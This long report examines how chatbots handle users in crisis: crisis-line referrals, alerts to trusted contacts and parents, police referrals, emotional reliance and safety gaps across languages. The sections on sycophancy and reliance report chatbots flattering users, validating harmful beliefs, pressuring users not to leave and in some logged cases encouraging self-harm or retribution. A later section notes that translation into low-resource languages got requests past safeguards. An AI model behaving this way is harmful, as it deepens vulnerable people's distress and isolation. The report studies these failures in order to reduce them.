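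A randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, suggests that the way a chatbot refers people to crisis services affects whether they use them. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues used a classifier to find users in crisis and gave some of them a short automated exchange about their reasons for not contacting a crisis service. In 2019 they reported that these users were 23% more likely than a control group to say they had used one. A chatbot could likewise ask what puts the user off. If a user fears that the police will come, it can tell them that the 988 crisis line reports that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve emergency services.

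The trial relied on users' own reports and didn't measure suicide attempts. No large chatbot operator appears to have published how many people tap on a crisis line, how many get through or what happens to them afterwards.

### Human review and the time it takes

OpenAI has a person read every case before it alerts a trusted contact, and it aims to finish each review in under an hour. It doesn't appear to have published how often it meets that target. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content.

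An alert that takes an hour to bring help is too slow for many people. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt and reported in 2009 that nearly half had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of it. Alerts are more likely to help people whose crises build over days. For the others, the chatbot's reply and the crisis line shown on the screen may be the only help that arrives in time.

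Having staff review flagged chats before alerting families also greatly reduces false alarms, but it gives users less privacy. Most flagged users aren't at risk, so reviewers will read many harmless conversations about intimate subjects. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and holds them to confidentiality rules.

### Contacts chosen in advance

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the chat. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message asking them to check in and warning that the system may have misunderstood.

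At launch, OpenAI said the feature covered self-harm, but its current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, mentions only suicide. OpenAI also promises there that it will not send a conversation to reviewers under this feature unless the user has received the warning. This makes the process unusually transparent, though some people may stop writing when they see the warning.

There is some evidence that chosen supporters can save lives. Cheryl King and colleagues asked suicidal teenagers in hospital to nominate caring adults, then trained these adults and phoned them weekly for three months. Of the 448 teenagers in the trial, two with nominated supporters and 13 with only the usual care had died 11 to 14 years later. These numbers are small and include deaths from all causes. The adults also got far more help than a text message provides, so Trusted Contact may do much less.

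Few people are likely to set up such a feature in the middle of a crisis. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned that they may find it difficult to set up, and the contact must accept before any alert can go out. An operator could instead suggest it when someone opens an account, or a few days after a crisis. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people have signed up or how many alerts it has sent.

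The objection that alerts betray a user's confidence is much weaker when the user chose both to turn them on and who receives them. It is stronger when a controlling partner insists on being the contact. Users can remove a contact at any time, but doing so may not be safe for someone with such a partner.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents with linked accounts in September 2025. According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), parents receive the alerts unless they opt out, and OpenAI accepts that some will be false alarms. In August 2026, OpenAI announced additional alerts about eating disorders.

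The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers an alert to parents by creating more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linking each to a parent account and posing as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit statements, such as a request for a plan to die. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

In longer tests, the institute received four alerts. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. OpenAI didn't repeat them as the conversations continued, and neither alert gave the time of the chat, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current.

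OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but it didn't say how many. It concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on the severity of a single one. This fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it. A better test would be to link new accounts, use them for homework for a week and then disclose a crisis.

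The institute says that some mental health apps designed for teenagers were faster, phoning a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* also found that apps with licensed professionals on hand were safer. ChatGPT has far more users, so phoning parents this quickly would require many more reviewers or a higher threshold for calling.

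Other companies give parents different information. Since March 2025, Character.AI has offered parents a weekly email showing how much time a teenager spends on the service and which characters they talk to. It doesn't include what the teenager writes, so parents wouldn't learn of a crisis from it. In February 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms, and said it was building similar alerts for its AI.

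Like other parental controls, an alert can put a teenager in danger if the parent is contributing to the crisis. A tester playing one of the institute's characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Leaving the transcript out of the alert would hardly protect her, because her father would still learn that she had talked about suicide. A trained reviewer who read her message could hold back the alert, but only if the operator's rules allowed it. Adam's Law addresses this risk by letting operators offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, unless a child has already seriously harmed themselves.

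Letting teenagers choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help more. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring this, with parental oversight, but it launched Trusted Contact only for adults. Parental oversight might stop this from helping a child with a violent parent.

Alerts may also stop teenagers from confiding in a chatbot. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 adolescents listen to recordings of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return to such a doctor, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. The exceptions put some teenagers off, but most were still willing to return. Operators can reduce teenagers' sense of betrayal by explaining beforehand when alerts are sent and sending them only when the danger is serious. Teenagers may still switch to a chatbot that sends no alerts,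 and no operator seems to have published figures on whether they do.

### Emergency services for people at risk of suicide

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* contrasted this with a human therapist, who "would be mandated" to report that a patient was a danger to herself. But therapists have different duties in different American states, and can often arrange urgent care without calling the police.

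Altman told The Guardian that it "may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" when young people seriously discuss suicide and OpenAI can't reach their parents. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, the company had released no written policy at the time and hadn't settled which authorities it would contact.

Sending emergency services without consent can save someone who has already taken an overdose, but it can also bring armed officers. About one in five people shot dead by American police between 2015 and 2024 showed signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. Some places send unarmed crisis teams instead, but a chatbot operator can't count on one being available and may not know where the user is.

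Crisis counsellors can often help callers at imminent risk without using force. In a 2016 study of 491 such calls to the American lifeline, Gould and colleagues reported that counsellors had won the caller's cooperation in about three-quarters of them and had sent emergency services without that cooperation in about a quarter. A counsellor can ask questions, hear slurred speech and change course, which a reviewer reading a chat afterwards cannot do. It therefore makes sense to connect most users to a crisis line and let the counsellor decide whether to send emergency services. The case for calling an ambulance directly is strongest when someone writes that they have already hurt themselves and then stops replying.

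### Threats to other people

Operators are more willing to call the police when a user threatens someone else. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up and then about raping and murdering his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. By then he was also threatening the woman's family.

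Police arrested him after checking on the woman, who had saved many harassing messages from him. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none. Even if he had no guns, the woman's records showed that she was in danger, which the chats alone couldn't have established.

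In another case, OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 but told nobody. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who police allege killed eight people eight months later in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse, including violence, had detected the account. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is the law firm of the Raine family's lawyer.

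OpenAI's standard for referring an account was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it had found no planning that met this standard. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the criteria had become more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar's account. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the name. Banning an account therefore doesn't end the danger, and can leave the operator knowing less about it.

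*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, just over two a day for a product with more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison, as *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out. The number also doesn't show how many referrals led police to a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Since July it has also told parents linked to a teenager's account when it deactivates that account over violence.

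According to a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks. One conversation allegedly contained threats against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

The legal comparison is with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist there that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

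That duty is based on the relationship between therapist and patient, and American law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from its customers. Victims' families can argue that an operator takes on a similar duty once its staff have read and assessed a threat. If courts agreed, reviewers would have reason to report doubtful cases, since a missed attack could cost the company far more than a needless police visit would. A duty that applied only to threats an operator had actually seen could also give companies a reason not to look for them.

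American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. A similar rule for threats would produce many more false reports, because a genuine plan for violence is usually harder to recognise than an abuse image. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes such a rule for threats and argues instead for greater openness from AI companies in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

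## Emotional reliance and design that prolongs use

Hotline banners, alerts and police reports respond to signs of danger in what a user writes. A chatbot can also harm someone through hundreds of replies that each look harmless. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot every evening that her sister doesn't understand her, and it always answers that her feelings make sense and that she deserves better. No filter would block any of these replies, yet after three months she may have stopped phoning her sister.

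Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when doing so is inaccurate or against their interest. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Sycophancy can increase reliance, because a chatbot that always agrees is easy to talk to. But a chatbot can also give uselessly kind feedback on an essay to a student who feels no attachment to it.

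### Training on user approval

When developers train a model on feedback, they have it write many responses, then they score the responses with reward signals and make the high-scoring ones more likely. If part of the score comes from users' ratings, the model learns to write what users like to read.

Many users like chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans try three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked to pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

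This problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

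OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The results of the tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

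The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured user approval, which the training had just taught the model to win. The update began reaching users on 24 April. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. It has since committed to blocking releases over faults in behaviour even when user data look good. The withdrawn update can't have caused all the harm that people attribute to GPT-4o, because Adam Raine died about two weeks before it was released.

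### Memory, personas and appeals to stay

Users of companion chatbots interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said they told their chatbots more over time. Some felt "seen" because of a sense of emotional continuity, and shared more than they had intended.

General assistants are becoming more like companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

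Some chatbots also message users without being prompted. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to send a follow-up within 14 days to people who had sent them at least five messages. The chatbots would stop if the person ignored the first follow-up. Even one follow-up can bring back someone who had no other reason to return.

Companion apps may also make it harder for users to end a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play users who chatted briefly with six apps and then said goodbye. More than a third of the 1,200 replies they collected used emotional pressure. The chatbot might imply that the user was neglecting it, press them with questions or carry on as though they hadn't said goodbye. People who received such replies sometimes engaged more after the goodbye, and the largest increase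 was 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A few extra messages don't amount to dependence, but the apps made these appeals after only four replies, so even new users can encounter them.

Character.AI made a similar appeal to users who were deleting their accounts, warning them in a message quoted by Neuroscience News that they would lose "the love we shared". The example comes from research by Karen Shen and colleagues, who argue in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that chatbot design may be partly to blame for addictive use.

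Whether a company removes such features depends partly on how it measures success. If it rewards longer sessions, its staff have a reason to keep the features. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI says it looks at return visits instead. This removes the incentive to stretch a conversation, but a lonely user who comes back every night still counts as a success. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the April rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could work better if the company asked people weeks later whether ChatGPT had helped them, but it doesn't appear to have published how it measures long-term satisfaction.

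### How repeated agreement can build a delusion

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who gradually becomes certain of something false. In their example, she starts out thinking it equally likely that vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

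1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence about vaccines.
3. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary.
4. The user assumes that the chatbot chose impartially, and revises her belief.

She revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

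new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

In the simulation, a piece of evidence supporting the false belief that vaccines are dangerous has a 60% chance of appearing if the belief is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each reply that presents such evidence therefore multiplies the simulated user's odds for the belief by 1.5. One reply raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and three raise it to 77%. She then voices the belief about three times in four, which gives the chatbot more chances to confirm it. Once confirming replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve, she is more than 99% sure.

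Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood when the chatbot was always sycophantic, compared with hardly any when it was impartial.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to report. In the simulation, 40% of the evidence supports the false belief, but a chatbot that can choose between two pieces will find at least one that supports it in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). Warning users about sycophancy also helped but didn't fully protect them.

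These simulated users have no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, so the 50% figure doesn't predict what happens to real people. But the model shows that someone can reason well and still be misled if they don't know how the chatbot selected its evidence.

Hopelessness could grow in a similar way, though Chandra and colleagues didn't model it. Suppose a man believes that nobody would miss him. He mentions a friend who didn't reply and a brother who forgot his birthday, and the chatbot agrees that this must feel like proof that they don't care. It never asks about the colleague who drove him home last week. He becomes more certain and states the belief more bluntly, the chatbot responds with more sympathy, and he eventually stops calling the people who could prove him wrong.

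An experiment supports the part of this account about selective evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". Participants stated a guess, and a chatbot showed them another sequence. Only 5.9% found the rule with GPT-5.1 in its default form, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot showed random even numbers regardless of their guess. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses.

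Among participants who used a version told to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery, and an operator that only removed compliments might not fix the main fault. But a five-minute number puzzle is much less personal than a belief about one's family or health.

Similar patterns appear in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages.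 The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to chat for a long time anyway may have been more likely to bring it up. The study by Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how often such spirals occur or whether the flattery caused them.

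### What longer studies found about loneliness and reliance

Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and required them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

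Participants who used the chatbot longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. On average, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

The random assignment makes the comparisons between voice and text more informative. After adjustment for time spent, people who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. But voice also affected how long people used the chatbot, which was 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, so adjusting for time can distort the comparison.

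*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Those whose use stayed intensive tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to stay at home and chat. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

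Randomised studies give better evidence of cause. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, then assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by six points on a 100-point scale and made people more interested in AI companionship, but didn't improve emotional or social health. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

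In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,364 American adults over three weeks. Those who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people than those who used a neutral one, but they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect of everyday chats may be even smaller.

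Giving up AI may reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the control group. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. The difference was still present two weeks later. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help.

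That trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI in exchange for payment. Those who gave it up for two weeks received $80, while those who gave it up for one day received less than $6. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Mood and broader well-being didn't improve significantly.

Companion apps can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which they relieved it more than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant did, and about as much as a conversation with a human stranger. But in another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

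These findings are compatible because the studies compare chatbots with different alternatives. A housebound widower may feel better after an evening with a companion app than after watching television, while a student who uses the same app instead of having dinner with her flatmates may lose more than she gains. Average effects in all these trials are small, and no trial lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for hours a day over several years.

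### Which remedies work

Break reminders are easy to add, and OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT in August 2025. No operator appears to have published a trial of whether they reduce use or reliance. Evidence from gambling is discouraging, though chatbot users may respond differently. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported that when a pop-up interrupted people who had played 1,000 games in a row on an online slot machine, about 0.7% stopped. With a reworded message, 1.4% stopped.

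Users who are reminded that they are talking to AI often already know it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which 98% of participants who saw no label still recognised that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence, which suggests that disclosing a chatbot's purpose may help more than disclosing that it is a machine. Many of the users in Moore and colleagues' logs seem to have known that they were talking to AI, but they believed that it was conscious.

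Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that such reminders could also deepen the distress of users who are already isolated. This concern is plausible but untested. Requiring a chatbot to answer honestly when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human is easier to defend, but operators can't assume that their chatbot will do so. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that role-play personas made models less likely to disclose that they were AI, and that longer persona descriptions reduced disclosure further. An explicit instruction to disclose helped some models much more than others.

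Limiting memory had little effect in the best available test, in which Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier chats. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but mostly had no effect on attachment or well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots retained nothing between sessions, and people still felt increasingly understood by them. Memory may matter more over several years, but removing it while keeping a flattering persona would probably change little.

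There is better evidence for making the persona less human-like. Relationship-avoiding versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial produced less attachment, and participants found them just as helpful and liked them more over time. But of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model from 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. A reasonable target is therefore a friendly assistant that doesn't claim feelings or a life of its own. This should reduce attachment, but the trial gives no evidence that it would make people happier.

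Training against sycophancy deals most directly with harmful agreement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a second step removed validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies. Its users were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic chatbot, but they didn't feel better overall. Most people preferred the sycophantic version, so letting users choose a personality is unlikely to solve the problem. OpenAI's improved scores for emotional reliance don't show whether users become less reliant.

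Operators can also add protective instructions to the system prompt. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) pushed small models towards harmful ways of supporting people in crisis, then found that such instructions made the models' replies significantly safer in simulated conversations. Whether the instructions would add much to a commercial model that already has safety training remains untested.

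### When a familiar chatbot changes

Fixing a chatbot can hurt people who are attached to the old version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

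Replika's users had a similar experience in early 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play and many found their companions suddenly cold. The company restored the feature for existing customers. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it.

Attachment can form much faster than these cases suggest. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to a chatbot the researchers had assigned them. Some of this was probably politeness, but those who said goodbye also reported feeling much sadder about conversations ending.

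A change to a chatbot can be dangerous for someone with delusions. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users repeatedly expressed fear that a company would erase "their" chatbot. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and encouraged retribution if he still wanted it afterwards.

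A company can still withdraw a harmful model despite these reactions, but it has reason to announce the withdrawal well in advance, let people save their conversations and watch for signs of crisis during the change. It could also phase in a less flattering model for a randomly chosen group of users first and compare their distress with that of users who switched all at once. No operator appears to have published such a comparison.

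## Keeping protection equal across languages and cultures

Most tests of how chatbots respond to people in distress are in English, as are all 718 conversations in DistressBench. A chatbot that passes these tests may still respond badly to someone who describes the same distress in Kiswahili, or in Telugu, which has about 80 million native speakers.

### Why safeguards learned in English transfer unevenly

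Most of the examples and feedback that developers use to teach models to respond safely are in English. Some of this training carries over to other languages, because models represent similar ideas in partly similar ways across languages. But in 2023 researchers found that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training and testing models, often got it past the safeguards of leading models. *All Languages Matter* (2023) also reported more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

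Developers have since replaced those models, but the early results help explain the problem. Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 2 for safety. According to figures in *The Language Barrier* (2024), it gave 54% fewer harmful answers than the base model in five languages with plentiful text, but only 29% fewer in five low-resource languages, including Igbo and Urdu.

*MPO* (2025) found a similar pattern inside three small open models. Their preference for safe answers over unsafe ones was significantly weaker in lower-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of prompts. Within a language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions had very similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so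 it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

Models also process some languages in less meaningful pieces. Before a model receives a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which in English are usually words or large parts of words. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary from the most common sequences in its training text, so it may break a Telugu word into fragments that mean little on their own. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *Multilingual Large Language Model* (2024) points out that the extra tokens also make some languages more expensive to process.

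Developers often train guard models on examples translated from English. A model can learn the Spanish for "I want to kill myself" from these translations, but not the different words an older woman in Oaxaca would use to express the same thought.

Some expressions of distress don't translate literally. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use the word *kufungisisa*, roughly "thinking too much", for a state that can accompany depression and anxiety. A classifier that saw only the English translation might label it as worry about work. Dialect, slang, transliteration (writing one language in another's script) and mixing languages in one message make distress even harder to detect. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that safety training can become less effective on mixed-language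 prompts.

### What recent benchmarks found

On some tests, the strongest models no longer show a gap between languages, but many other models do. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models 2,680 prompts in four languages and had GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers for safety on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares English with all four languages combined, which understates the gap because a quarter of the prompts are in English. The third column below excludes English from the average.

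| Model | English | Other three languages (calculated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | +0.04 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores, so this test is too easy to reveal any gap they might have between languages. A model can also protect users about equally across languages but still protect them poorly. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, was slightly safer outside English but scored far below the best models in every language.

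The results are worse for South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people, and the safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If agreement required all 12 languages to match, the standard was demanding, because even if each language independently produced the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others gave unsafe answers.

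Guard models can perform very well in English but worse in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested them on safety policies for African languages. In English, the open guard model gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. *UbuntuGuard* calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to low-resource languages.

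Benchmarks that only count refusals miss harmful agreement. Suppose a woman writes in Hindi that her family would be happier without her, and the chatbot agrees that she has become a burden. She hasn't asked for anything it could refuse, so a refusal test wouldn't cover her case. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for this gap. It adds that in languages a model handles poorly, such tests can confuse unsafe answers with ungrammatical ones.

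The choice of languages and prompts in a safety benchmark also matters. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes one benchmark with 75,000 prompts in only five widely used European languages, and another, LinguaSafe, that combines translated, culturally adapted and natively written prompts in 12 languages. A benchmark like LinguaSafe is more likely to contain what people really write.

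### Tests by governments and companies

Government AI institutes have tried to develop a common method. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A language model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its verdicts.

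On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst at resisting prompts that try to override their instructions. At least one of them gave acceptable answers to these prompts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so scarce data can't fully explain the low scores. On privacy, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best language for one model and 14 below for the other.

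The exercise left out suicide and self-harm, and both models date from 2024, so its findings about LLM judges may be more useful now than the models' scores. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. These error rates are as large as many of the gaps between languages that benchmarks report. A benchmark graded only by an LLM could therefore miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist.

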